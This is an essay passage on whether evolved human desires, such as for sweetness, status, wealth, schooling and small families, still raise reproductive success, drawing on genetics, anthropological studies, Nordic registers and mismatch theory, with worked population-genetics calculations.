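Mutations break every gene from time to time. In animals that eat fruit, individuals with a broken sweet receptor presumably left fewer descendants, so the damaged copies stayed rare. In animals that eat only meat, nothing removed them. Buss and colleagues would predict this, since an adaptation gradually decays once selection stops maintaining it. Birds in general lack *Tas1r2*, but hummingbirds live on nectar, and in their ancestors the receptor for savoury tastes changed until it responded to sugar. A mere by-product would be unlikely to follow diet this closely.

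Some doubt remains about the cats, because the gene may have broken first and helped turn them away from plants. The genetics is very good evidence that detecting sugar was useful. But detecting sugar is different from craving it, so the genetics provides little evidence about how much anyone should like sweet food.

It is harder to check that jealousy was selected for. David Buss argues that a man whose partner slept with someone else risked raising another man's child, while a woman whose partner fell in love with someone else risked losing his help. Selection should therefore have made men more sensitive to sexual infidelity and women more sensitive to emotional infidelity. The main evidence is a questionnaire that asks people to imagine their partner having passionate sex with a rival and forming a deep attachment to one, and to choose which is worse. In the 1992 American study that started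 the debate, 60% of the men and 17% of the women said the sex was worse.

The philosopher David Buller, in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind* (2009), explains the answers with a single kind of jealousy, shared by both sexes, in which people get upset in proportion to the threat to their relationship. Both sexes also tend to believe that men are more likely than women to have sex without emotional involvement. A man is therefore quicker than a woman to take a partner's affair as a sign of attachment to someone else. Two findings support Buller's explanation. Only about a quarter of German men find the sexual infidelity worse, so they are closer to the American women than to the American men. Gay men are even less likely than heterosexual women to find it worse, and also less likely to think that it threatens the relationship.

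Buss and colleagues reply that the evidence for their view of male jealousy comes from many methods, samples and cultures. A better questionnaire would say that the partner has both had sex with someone else and become emotionally attached to them, and ask which hurts more. Then it wouldn't matter whether people think one implies the other. Buss's team published such a test in 1999, and more men than women still chose the sex. A defender can say that nothing triggers the special male sensitivity in gay men because paternity is not at stake between two men. That may be right, but it would be stronger support for the theory if it had been predicted in advance rather than added to explain the result.

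Both sides accept that jealousy evolved, but they dispute whether men and women evolved different forms of it. A man who says that evolution made him mind sexual infidelity more is therefore relying on a claim that is still in dispute.

### The charge of storytelling

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, the most famous attack on explanations of this kind, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) complain about repairs made after the fact. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the arches were there to hold the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accuse biologists of the same mistake. They say biologists break an animal into traits, find a purpose for each one, and, when a purpose turns out to be wrong, look for another instead of asking whether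 the trait has one at all.

Their example is an experiment by David Barash on mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were out looking for food, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates the first time, and much less later. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival before there are eggs. But the males might have recognised the dummy, and Barash could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When another team repeated the work with eastern bluebirds, no male attacked his mate after inspecting the dummy. The team didn't question Barash's explanation, but suggested that their own birds couldn't be so choosy because replacement females were scarce.

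Gould and Lewontin objected to accepting an explanation just because it is plausible. They did not deny that selection is the most important cause of evolution. *From computers to cultivation* argues that inferring a trait's function from its form works if all traits are adaptations, if it is easy to say what the trait is, and if plausible explanations are hard to find. With human desires the last condition nearly always fails, because it is easy to think of a plausible evolutionary reason even for liking golf.

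The biologist David Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, replies that these explanations are testable but that testing takes time, and he admits that some researchers had been in too much of a hurry to do it. One of Gould and Lewontin's own anecdotes supports him. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that fingerprint ridges exist to shelter the openings of the sweat glands, which he thought lay between the ridges. Galton replied that the openings are on top of the ridges, so looking at a finger was enough to refute a plausible explanation.

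Buss and colleagues add that some evolutionary hypotheses fail, such as the idea that the female orgasm helps to transport sperm, for which they judged the evidence weak. They also list thirty findings about people that came from thinking about adaptation, and say they could find none that came from thinking about spandrels. This is a fair argument for the method as a source of ideas, but weaker evidence that the explanations are true, because one of the thirty is the design of male sexual jealousy.

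Buller's other objections concern the past. Knowing that our ancestors had to attract mates tells us very little, because other animals have to as well, and their methods vary widely: bowerbirds build decorated bowers, and hangingflies offer dead prey. Anything more specific about courtship in the Pleistocene is mostly guesswork. A partial reply is that evolutionary psychologists seldom argue this way. *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?* looked at 104 papers from two of the field's journals in 2013 and found that 17% reasoned from the problems of Pleistocene or hunter-gatherer life, while about 80% tested hypotheses drawn from general evolutionary principles. This reply works better for research in those journals than for someone who justifies his temper with a story about Pleistocene life.

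Buller also argues that biologists usually work out what a trait is for by comparing related species, and that this is impossible for traits such as language because the relatives who might have shared them are extinct. Saad (2020), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Psychology Offers a Rapprochement to Cultural Psychology*, answers that evolutionary psychologists make up for this by combining evidence from different cultures, periods and disciplines, and so set themselves a higher standard than most scientists do. That may be true, but the combined evidence still has to be something a rival explanation wouldn't predict. Comparisons with cats and hummingbirds provide such evidence for the taste for sweetness, but nothing comparable exists for the wish to be famous after one's death.

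Finally, Buller rejects the saying that modern skulls house a Stone Age mind. He argues that fear, rage and lust are older than mammals, and that selection can change a population markedly in as few as 18 generations, about 450 years for humans. Buss and colleagues already accept that each adaptation evolved over its own period, which answers the point about old emotions. Whether human desires have changed much recently depends on how fast selection works.

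### What blind selection has found

The best evidence that selection finds things people miss comes from the laboratory, where people can watch selection happen. In 1993 David Bartel and Jack Szostak wanted a ribozyme (an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction) that could join two strands of RNA. The biochemist David Deamer describes how, instead of designing one, they made RNA strands about 300 units long with random sequences, attached them to beads and added a short piece of RNA. The few strands that joined themselves to the short piece then carried a label, so the experimenters could separate them from the rest, copy them and repeat the process.

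Joining activity rose about a thousandfold in the first three rounds, or about tenfold per round. After ten rounds it was 7 million times the starting level, and two main kinds of molecule had taken over. The gain over the last seven rounds was roughly three-and-a-half-fold per round, so the easy improvements seem to have come early.

Specialists still misjudge such molecules. Ellington Lab's *On ribozymes* (2014) describes a ribozyme so finicky that the post's author thought it was a beautiful dead end, until Philipp Holliger's group revived hopes of using it to make an RNA copier. The post attributes this misjudgment to its author's "terrible instincts", but adds that selection gives amazing results only when the experimenters are technically excellent. The choice of test also matters. Gerald Joyce's group evolved another RNA copier by testing in every round whether it could keep adding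 units to a growing strand. It can make unusually complex RNAs, but accuracy remains a problem, as the headline of Chemistry World's *Self-replicating RNA may lack the fidelity needed to originate life* indicates.

Programmers have had similar surprises. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Charles Ofria tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. After Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. In another case, researchers evolved ways of walking for a six-legged robot, selecting for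 as little contact between its feet and the floor as possible. One solution avoided foot contact entirely, which they had assumed was impossible, by flipping the robot over and having it walk on its elbows.

These cases are good evidence that people are bad at predicting what selection will produce, but poor evidence of how often it produces something good, because researchers collected them for being surprising. Selecting for desires was also much harder than selecting among Bartel and Szostak's molecules. The first tube held more than a thousand trillion different sequences, around ten thousand times the number of people who have ever lived, and all of them faced one clear test. If a genetic variant slightly changed someone's taste for gossip, its effect on survival and reproduction was obscured by the much larger effects of famines, infections and falling trees.

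Selection can act on customs too. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day. A woman might notice that boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness. But enough cyanide can remain to poison her family over several years, and she would have no obvious reason to blame the shortcut. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the full method, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of Africa.

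Henrich's explanation is that people with safer habits did better and others copied them, without anyone working the method out. This is credible because the feedback is as bad as it was for Samuelson and Swinkels's swamp full of snakes. But nobody watched the custom develop, and some of the steps also produce useful starch and flour. The case is also an odd one to use in defence of inborn desires, because the custom is valuable for keeping people from acting on their desire to save time.

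### Where selection gets stuck

Selection favours a change only if it is beneficial when it appears, so it can stop at a design that is better than any slightly different one but still poor. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest the appendix as an example. People would probably be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't gradually eliminate it. Sometimes the necessary variation doesn't exist. Dairy farmers want cows that have mostly daughters, but Buss and colleagues report that every attempt to breed them has failed.

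Many genes also have several effects. A variant called ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes diarrhoea less common in childhood and may protect early mental development. If a gene for a strong desire works like this, the desire could be a drawback that came with some other benefit. Selection could then have favoured the gene even if the desire itself had never been useful.

The sickle-cell gene shows how far selection can fall short of the best outcome. One sickle copy protects against malaria, but two cause a serious blood disease. Everyone would be protected without getting the disease if they all had exactly one sickle copy, but each parent passes on one of their two versions of the gene at random. When both parents have one sickle copy, a child has a 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%, chance of inheriting two. Another 25% of children inherit none and have no protection, and only half inherit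 exactly one, like their parents.

Suppose that malaria reduces the number of offspring by 10% in people without the sickle variant, and that people with two copies have no offspring. Selection then keeps the variant at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or one eleventh of all copies of the gene. About 17% of babies have one copy of the variant, 83% have none, and just under 1% have two, which gives them a fatal disease. Average reproductive success is 90.9% of what it would be if everyone had one copy, compared with 90% if nobody had the variant. Selection has therefore achieved one eleventh of the possible gain, and it will not do any better as long as these are the only two variants.

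Competition can leave everyone worse off. Peahens prefer large tails because only healthy males can grow them, and once peahens have this preference, a peacock with a modest tail loses his chance to breed. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that peafowl able to negotiate would soon agree on something plainer. Human displays of status may have the same structure. In a starker example, Gould and Lewontin describe a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. It spreads quickly, but if the food supply hasn't grown, the extra young starve and the population is no larger. So even when a desire is a working adaptation, everyone might be better off if they all had less of it.

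Genes in the same body can also conflict. A gene normally reaches half of its carrier's offspring. One that reaches 90% of them is passed on 1.8 times as often as usual, and it will spread while rare even if carriers have 40% fewer offspring, because 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. Like Orgel and Crick's selfish DNA, such a gene spreads without helping its carriers, though nobody has traced a human desire to one.

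### How fast selection works

Even a helpful variant takes time to spread, so one answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary optimality challenge is that we may not have evolved an improvement yet. Their example is a recessive mutation, which has an effect only in people with two copies. They write that if it raises fitness by 0.1%, it takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of the population to 50%. That figure is correct for a gene that helps with each copy, but not for a recessive one.

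Let p be the variant's share of all copies of the gene, and s its advantage. If each copy raises fitness by s, then p grows by about s × p × (1 − p) per generation. The time from 0.01% to 50% is

(1/s) × ln 9,999 = 1,000 × 9.21 ≈ 9,210 generations

which is Bostrom and Sandberg's number. If the variant is recessive, only people with two copies benefit, and p grows by about s × p² × (1 − p). The time is then

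(1/s) × (ln 9,999 + 10,000 − 2) ≈ 10,007,000 generations

The 10,000 is one divided by the starting share, and it far outweighs everything else. When one copy in 10,000 is the new variant, only one person in 100 million has two copies of it, so selection has almost nobody to favour. Getting from 0.01% to 1% takes about 99% of the total time.

| Advantage s | Every copy helps | Recessive |
|---|---|---|
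| 0.1% | 9,210 generations (230,000 years) | 10 million generations (250 million years) |
| 1% | 921 generations (23,000 years) | 1 million generations (25 million years) |
| 10% | 92 generations (2,300 years) | 100,000 generations (2.5 million years) |

In practice, a rare recessive variant would nearly always vanish by chance long before then, or become common by chance and only afterward benefit from selection. The correction strengthens Bostrom and Sandberg's argument, since some improvements are even harder for evolution to reach than they thought.

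The right mutation also has to occur and survive. Gould and Lewontin put the chance that a new helpful mutation becomes established at twice its advantage, or one in 500 for an advantage of 0.1%. A population of 10,000 breeding adults carries 20,000 copies of the DNA. If a particular change to one letter happens once in 100 million copies, it occurs about once in 5,000 generations, and the average wait for one that becomes established is 2.5 million generations. If any of a thousand different mutations would work, the wait falls to 2,500 generations. Selection is therefore much better at adjusting a desire that many genes influence than at making a change that requires one particular mutation. In a population of that size, chance also largely determines whether a variant spreads or disappears if its advantage is below about one in 10,000.

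Evolution is sometimes fast. Adults in some populations can digest milk because of variants that spread within the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, as Bostrom and Sandberg note. A variant needs an advantage of roughly 2% to 5% per copy to go from 0.01% to 50% in that time, which is very large by the usual standards of natural selection. To go from 1% to half the population in Buller's 18 generations, it would need an advantage of about 29%. Changes that quick more often come from small shifts in many variants that are already common. So human desires may well have shifted somewhat since farming began, but a complicated new one is unlikely to have evolved in that time.

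Evolutionary arguments give the least support to the desire for few children. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, fewer than three generations ago. Even a variant that gave its carriers a 10% reproductive advantage in a world with the pill would by now have grown only from 1% of the population to about 1.3%.

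## Measuring whether acting on the desire still leaves more descendants

The tracking claim, that acting on human desires leads to reproductive success, is in one way easier to test than the design claim. Researchers can count the children of people who have status, money, schooling or small families and compare them with everyone else's, without having to reconstruct the Pleistocene. Studies in dozens of societies have done this, and some found opposite results. Part of the disagreement is real, since acting on a desire may lead to more children among herders but not in Stockholm. The rest comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

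### What to count

The usual measure is how many children a person has, which would mislead if people from large families had few children themselves. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson checked this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012). They took 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and traced their descendants to 2009.

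The results depend on which generation is counted. Compared with people from higher white-collar families, those born to unskilled manual workers had fewer children (by 0.16 standard deviations) and fewer grandchildren (by 0.12), but more great-grandchildren (by 0.20). The poorer lineages were ahead in great-grandchildren only because they had started their families about a year earlier in each generation, so more of their great-grandchildren had been born by 2009.

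Because some great-grandchildren had not yet been born, Goodman and colleagues calculated a long-term score for each original member of the cohort. For each living descendant, they multiplied the number of further children the descendant could expect by the descendant's relatedness to the original member, then added up the results. A grandchild who can expect 1.6 more children adds 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4 to the score. The score correlates at 0.84 with the original member's number of children, at 0.97 with the number of grandchildren, and at only 0.73 with the unfinished count of great-grandchildren. The number of children is therefore a fair substitute for long-run reproductive success, at least in twentieth-century Sweden.

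Leaving childless people out of a study can reverse its result. Suppose a quarter of poor men and a tenth of rich men have no children, and poor fathers average 2.3 children and rich fathers 2.1. Poor men have more children on average if the study counts only fathers, but across all men, the rich average 1.89 children and the poor 1.73.

Nearly all of this research counts people's own descendants but misses any help they gave their nieces and nephews, so it measures reproductive success rather than inclusive fitness. It also measures what people have rather than what they want, and a man who craves status all his life may never get any.

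### Status in small-scale societies

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) is the best summary for societies without modern contraception. It combined 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers. Status covered physical size and strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and the reproductive outcomes ranged from number of wives to number of surviving children.

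The overall correlation between a man's status and his reproductive success was modest, at 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.31. If the number of surviving children has a standard deviation of three, a man one standard deviation above average in status would have about 0.6 more surviving children than the average man. Status would account for under 4% of the variation in the number of surviving children.

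The result depended on whether men could have several wives. Positive numbers in the table mean that higher status went with a better outcome.

| Outcome | Some men have several wives | Monogamy |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success (wives, affairs, early marriage) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Child survival | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

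Status seems to have raised men's reproductive success mainly by increasing births, and much less by keeping their children alive. Borgerhoff Mulder (2017) reports in *Review of Demography and Evolutionary Ecology of Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* that Hadza men in Tanzania with a reputation as good hunters had more and younger wives and remarried sooner, but their children were less likely to survive.

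Von Rueden and Jaeggi expected that status might matter less among foragers, who are often egalitarian, but the figure for foragers was 0.18, the same as for farmers. The figure for herders was 0.29, but it was based on only 15 results. The kind of status made no difference. Individual societies vary much more than these averages suggest. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, while Waorani warriors, who lived in a similar way, did not.

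High rank matters far more in other primates than in humans. Von Rueden and Jaeggi report a link of 0.80 between a male's rank and his mating success on the transformed scale they use, which equals an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. A defense of status-seeking that cites baboons therefore relies on a much stronger effect than the one found in humans.

These are correlations, and good health could give a man both status and children. The cleanest causal evidence concerns wealth. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia, where the government redistributed land to some families but not others. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and lower reproductive success where sons still inherited land from their parents, but siblings made little difference where the government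 had handed out the land. So land helped men to reproduce, at least when their brothers were competing for it.

Even if status causes men to leave more descendants, that would not show that wanting status does. Status is relative, so one man can rise only if another falls. The correlation compares high-status men with low-status men, who may have tried just as hard to rise.

### Birth spacing and family size

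A parent who had fewer children could leave more descendants if children in large families died often enough. The best-known case is the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari in southern Africa, whose women gave birth about once every four years. In *Hunter-gatherer studies and human evolution*, Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones trace the explanation to the anthropologist Richard Lee, who noticed that !Kung mothers carried each child until about the age of four. Lee calculated how much weight a mother would have to carry if her births were closer together. In 1978 Nicholas Blurton Jones and Richard Sibly added the weight of the food she had to bring home, and predicted that four-year gaps would give her the most surviving children.

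A woman who has children closer together gives birth to more of them, but more of them die. In a made-up example, a woman who gives birth every two years has five children in a decade, and if 40% survive, she is left with two. A woman who gives birth every four years has 2.5 on average, and if 88% survive, she is left with 2.2. When Blurton Jones tested the prediction on !Kung families in 1986, he found that short gaps went with many more deaths, and that a gap of about four years left the most surviving children.

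Critics found several problems. In *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*, Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell report Henry Harpending's suggestion that the !Kung population wasn't growing because of sexually transmitted infections, which became much more common when herders arrived in the 1950s. If disease is also why !Kung women averaged about five births, that average is little evidence of good planning. The same chapter describes Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado's work on the Ache of Paraguay. Short gaps between Ache births also went with more child deaths, but the effect was so weak that, by Hill and Hurtado's figures, women should have had their children much closer together than they did. The Ache also moved camp almost every day and still averaged about eight births, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on carrying.

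Blurton Jones (2016) returned to the question using Hadza data in *Inter-birth intervals*. He accepts that Ache mothers somehow keep a new baby from endangering the previous child, but points to many other populations in which close spacing does harm. His new analysis allowed for differences between mothers and for the gaps before and after each child. According to Borgerhoff Mulder, the original method and two modern ones all showed that Hadza women space their births optimally, though with somewhat more short gaps than predicted. She attributes some of these to doubtful data and some to fathers, who gain from a quick second birth because the marriage may not last.

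The evidence for optimal birth spacing is better than it was in 1986, but it doesn't support a desire for one child. A woman who has a baby every four years from age 19 to 39 has six children.

Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, studied total family size using surveys of 27 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, covering 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers. Each extra birth reduced the odds that a given child would live to five by 14%, after adjusting for the mother's height, schooling, wealth and other factors. At that rate, an extra birth still increases the expected number of surviving children. If the odds of survival in a family of four are 5.9 to 1, the average in the surveys, about 3.4 children live to five. With a fifth child, the odds fall to about 5.1 to 1, but the expected number of survivors rises to about 4.2.

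| Births | Chance that each child reaches five | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 3.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 76% | 6.1 |
| 12 | 64% | 7.7 |
| 15 | 53% | 7.9 |

The mother of eight loses about three times as many children as the mother of four, but still has nearly twice as many surviving children. In Lawson and colleagues' own model for Mali, the country with the highest child mortality, the number of births that leaves the most surviving children is about 14 for tall, educated, well-off women and 19 for women with few advantages. Those figures are well beyond most of the data, and no country averaged more than 7.3 births. Pregnancy must also do harm that the surveys don't capture, such as damage to the mother's own health. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found only one population, the Dogon of Mali, in which women with the largest families had fewer surviving children.

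A few well-educated children might still eventually produce more descendants than many poor ones. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this in the 1990s on men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with fewer children had better-educated children, but they did not gain extra grandchildren to make up for the smaller family. The Swedish study was a better test because the Albuquerque study used a haphazard sample and stopped at grandchildren.

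In Sweden, people from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, and some of the advantage reached the great-grandchildren. But this advantage did not lead to more descendants, and people from the largest families did slightly better on the long-term score, by 0.12 standard deviations. The more children the cohort members themselves had, the more later descendants they had, in a nearly straight line with no peak or levelling off.

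The advantage shrank with each generation. The original parents' family size accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among their children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren. An advantage that fades this quickly is unlikely to start producing extra descendants in later generations, so following the families for more than four generations would probably not change the result.

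### Status, money and schooling in industrial countries

In 1986 Daniel Vining called the failure of successful people in modern societies to have more children "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". If people evolved to seek status because it led to children, the rich should have large families, but in the data he reviewed their families were average or small.

Daniel Pérusse's 1993 study of men in Quebec suggested that the desire for status still led to more sex, but that the extra sex no longer produced more children. Pérusse asked the men about their sex lives and estimated how many pregnancies would have followed without contraception. Status explained as much as 62% of the variation in that estimate, but did not predict how many children the men had. The size of the effect is somewhat doubtful, because high-status men may exaggerate their sex lives more, and 62% is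 far higher than any comparable figure from the small-scale societies.

Better data have since partly resolved Vining's puzzle for men. Martin Kolk used Swedish tax registers to calculate how much each person born between 1940 and 1970 earned in total from age 20 to 60. Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every cohort, largely because poor men were more often childless. Women with higher lifetime incomes had fewer children in the older cohorts but more in the later ones.

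The kind of wealth also matters. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* analyses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a large American survey begun in 1979. Men with higher incomes or more assets had more children. Women with more assets also tended to have more children, but women with higher incomes tended to have fewer. One likely reason is that children reduce their mother's earnings, so a low income can be a result of having them. When she works fewer hours, her income falls, but the couple still owns assets such as their house.

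In many countries, more schooling has gone with fewer children for women but more for men, so a study that pooled the sexes could find no effect. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds this pattern in Estonia and lists similar results from Norway, Sweden, Finland and the United States. Marika Jalovaara and colleagues compared people born from 1940 onwards in four Nordic countries and found that the gap between more and less educated women had disappeared over time everywhere except Finland, while educated men still had more children than other men. In Chile, by contrast, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that women in higher social positions had clearly smaller families.

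Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder mention a year-by-year analysis in which having children interrupted women's education more than education kept them from having children. Rich or educated parents may also influence both their children's schooling and their children's wish for a family, a problem that comparing siblings helps with. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers who took the army's intelligence test. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.14 more. Brothers' shared upbringing cannot explain this difference, though poor health in one brother might.

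### What the genetic studies add

Geneticists add up the many small genetic differences that predict a trait, such as years of schooling, to give each person a polygenic score. They then check whether people with high scores have fewer children. If they do, the average score should fall in the next generation.

The expected change is easy to calculate. If a person one standard deviation above average has b more children than average, and everyone averages n children, the mean score changes each generation by about

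b / n standard deviations

When people average two children and have 0.06 fewer for each additional standard deviation of a trait, the trait's mean falls by 0.03 standard deviations per generation. A researcher needs a huge sample to detect a difference of six children per hundred people.

Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 and found that the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or 0.03 per generation. At that rate, it would take about 1,000 years to fall by one standard deviation. Jonathan Beauchamp (2016) estimated the equivalent decline among older Americans of European ancestry at about a month and a half of schooling per generation. Actual schooling rose by years over the same period, so the genetic trend made no visible difference.

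*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* uses the UK Biobank, a medical database of about half a million volunteers. Genetic scores that predict more education and higher earnings were associated with having fewer children, mostly among poorer people and those who became parents young. Among people who had their first child at the same age, higher scores were associated with having more children. This suggests that people with these variants have smaller families mainly because they start later. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a search among 785,604 Europeans for variants linked directly to number of children or childlessness. The search found 43 regions of the genome, associated with such things as puberty, sex hormones, age at first birth and menopause.

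These results are less secure than the sample sizes suggest, partly because of confounding. People inherit their variants from parents who also raised them, so a high genetic score for education partly reflects an educated home. Comparing siblings would deal with this, because chance decides which of a parent's variants each child receives, but it takes far more data.

The other problem is who ends up in the sample. Only about one in twenty of the people UK Biobank invited took part. Suppose there are 1,000 educated people with large families, 1,000 with small families, and the same numbers of uneducated people, so education and family size are unrelated. If 2% of the uneducated people with large families volunteer, and 10% of everyone else, the database gets 20 people from that group and 100 from each of the others. Half of the educated volunteers then have large families, compared with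 a sixth of the uneducated ones, so education appears to go with larger families when it doesn't. Other patterns of volunteering would make education appear to go with smaller families. The Icelandic and American samples have a related bias, because people had to live long enough to give DNA.

The genetic results also conflict with some of the register data. Educated Nordic men have more children than other men, but in Iceland, genetic variants linked to education are associated with having fewer children. The Estonian study mentions results from Wisconsin, where more schooling was associated with fewer children in both sexes, but a higher genetic score was associated with fewer children only in men. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* likewise contrasts the positive results for Swedish conscripts with negative ones from Iceland, and suggests that the relationship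 may vary by setting. The conflict may be partly because a genetic score for education also reflects the variants' other effects, which may include making people more willing to wait. For someone deciding whether to go to university, the outcomes of people who went are more relevant than the outcomes of people with the variants.

### Verdicts on four desires

| Desire | Without modern contraception | In industrial countries |
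|---|---|---|
| Status | Men with more of it had somewhat more surviving children; the evidence on women is thin | Men had more sex in Quebec, but no more children |
| Wealth | Men had more children, with the best causal evidence where sons inherit land | Men have more children; women's results vary with the measure and are turning positive in Sweden |
| Education | Too rare to test | Men often have more children; women had fewer, but the gap has closed in most Nordic countries |
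| Small families | Fewer descendants, although very short gaps between births can cost lives | Fewer descendants, as far as the great-grandchildren |

Wealthier men tend to have slightly more children almost everywhere, and before contraception so did higher-status men. In industrial countries, there is little evidence that status apart from money goes with having more children. Much of the modern advantage of wealth comes from not being so poor that nobody will start a family with you, so a comfortable man who works weekends for a promotion won't necessarily have more children, and may well have fewer. Whether more educated people have more children depends on their sex, country and decade.

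Acting on the desire for a small family leaves far fewer descendants in almost every setting where researchers have measured it. People in the Swedish cohort averaged 1.7 children each, below the two needed to replace a couple, and those who had more children left more descendants across the whole range of family sizes.

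## Testing whether a changed environment explains the gap

The liking for sweet food no longer brings more descendants, and the desire for a small family brings fewer. People usually explain such gaps by mismatch: a trait that raised fitness in the ancestral environment does harm or loses its effect in a new one. This explanation is convenient because it lets people admire evolution's designs while still objecting to their results. It is also easy to abuse, because nearly everything about modern life is new, and anyone can find some change to blame for nearly any problem.

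### What a mismatch claim must show

*The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) treats an evolved psychological mechanism as a rule that turns cues into behaviour. Anyone who claims a mismatch has to say what the mechanism is for, what rule it follows, and which cues and behaviour the rule originally connected. They must then show that either the cues or the consequences of the behaviour have changed. With sweetness, the cues changed from ripe fruit to fizzy drinks. The rule is still roughly to eat the sweetest thing available, and to eat it at once. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* points out that this made sense when the food might soon be gone. With contraception, the consequences changed. Couples have sex for the same reasons as before, but it no longer leads to a birth.

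*Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (Lea, Clark and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter test for diseases. The disease must be more common or more severe in the new environment, a specific difference between the environments must account for this, and researchers must find the bodily mechanism that connects that difference to the disease. For a desire, the two frameworks reduce to three conditions: the desire helped in the old environment, the environment has changed in a way the claimant can name, and that change causes the present harm. Popular accounts of mismatch often leave out the third condition.

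Even among diseases, few cases meet every condition down to the gene. One involves variants of the gene *APOL1*, which protect against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness and are common in parts of Africa where the parasites are common. In African Americans, who aren't exposed to the parasites, the same variants raise the risk of kidney disease. A variant of another gene, *CREBRF*, is a less clear case. It shows signs of past selection in Samoans and makes cells store more fat, which would have been useful in a famine. Carriers today have 1.3 times the usual risk of obesity, as the mismatch account predicts, but they are also less likely to have type 2 diabetes, which it doesn't predict.

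Li and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "harm." A mismatch can leave someone with fewer descendants, or make them worse off by their own standards. Eating a lot of refined sugar may do both. Contraception does only the first, since people who use it are getting what they want.

### Exaggerated stimuli

Experiments on birds provide the model for the sweet tooth. Herring gull chicks get fed by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his student Albert Perdeck held dummies in front of newly hatched chicks and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, which looks nothing like a gull, drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic plaster head. Tinbergen also reported that an oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant artificial egg and neglect its own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

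The chicks' rule evolved when the only bills they encountered were those of real gulls. Pecking hardest at the thinnest, reddest and most sharply marked of these got a chick fed. No chick starved because it preferred something redder than a bill, so selection set no upper limit on the preference. The same reasoning applies to sugar if nothing in the ancestral environment was sweet and common enough to do harm.

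The gull experiments are good evidence because the experimenters changed one feature at a time, though the work was messier than textbooks suggest. In 2009, Carel ten Cate showed that Tinbergen had adjusted some of his early results on the colour of the spot to correct for a flaw in the method, and that he left this out of his later accounts. When ten Cate and colleagues repeated the tests properly, the chicks did prefer red.

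Exaggerated stimuli can also harm animals outside the laboratory. In Western Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and dimpled glass resemble a female's wing cases. One kept trying while ants bit him. Such stimuli also occur in nature. Li and colleagues give the example of cuckoo chicks, whose loud begging gets them fed ahead of the host bird's own young.

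### What makes people overeat

If modern food works like the red rod, people offered it should eat more than they need. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) tested this on ten men and ten women who lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They were given mostly ultra-processed food, which is made from industrial extracts and additives, for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers offered each person twice as much food as they needed, told them to eat as much or as little as they liked, and matched the meals offered on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

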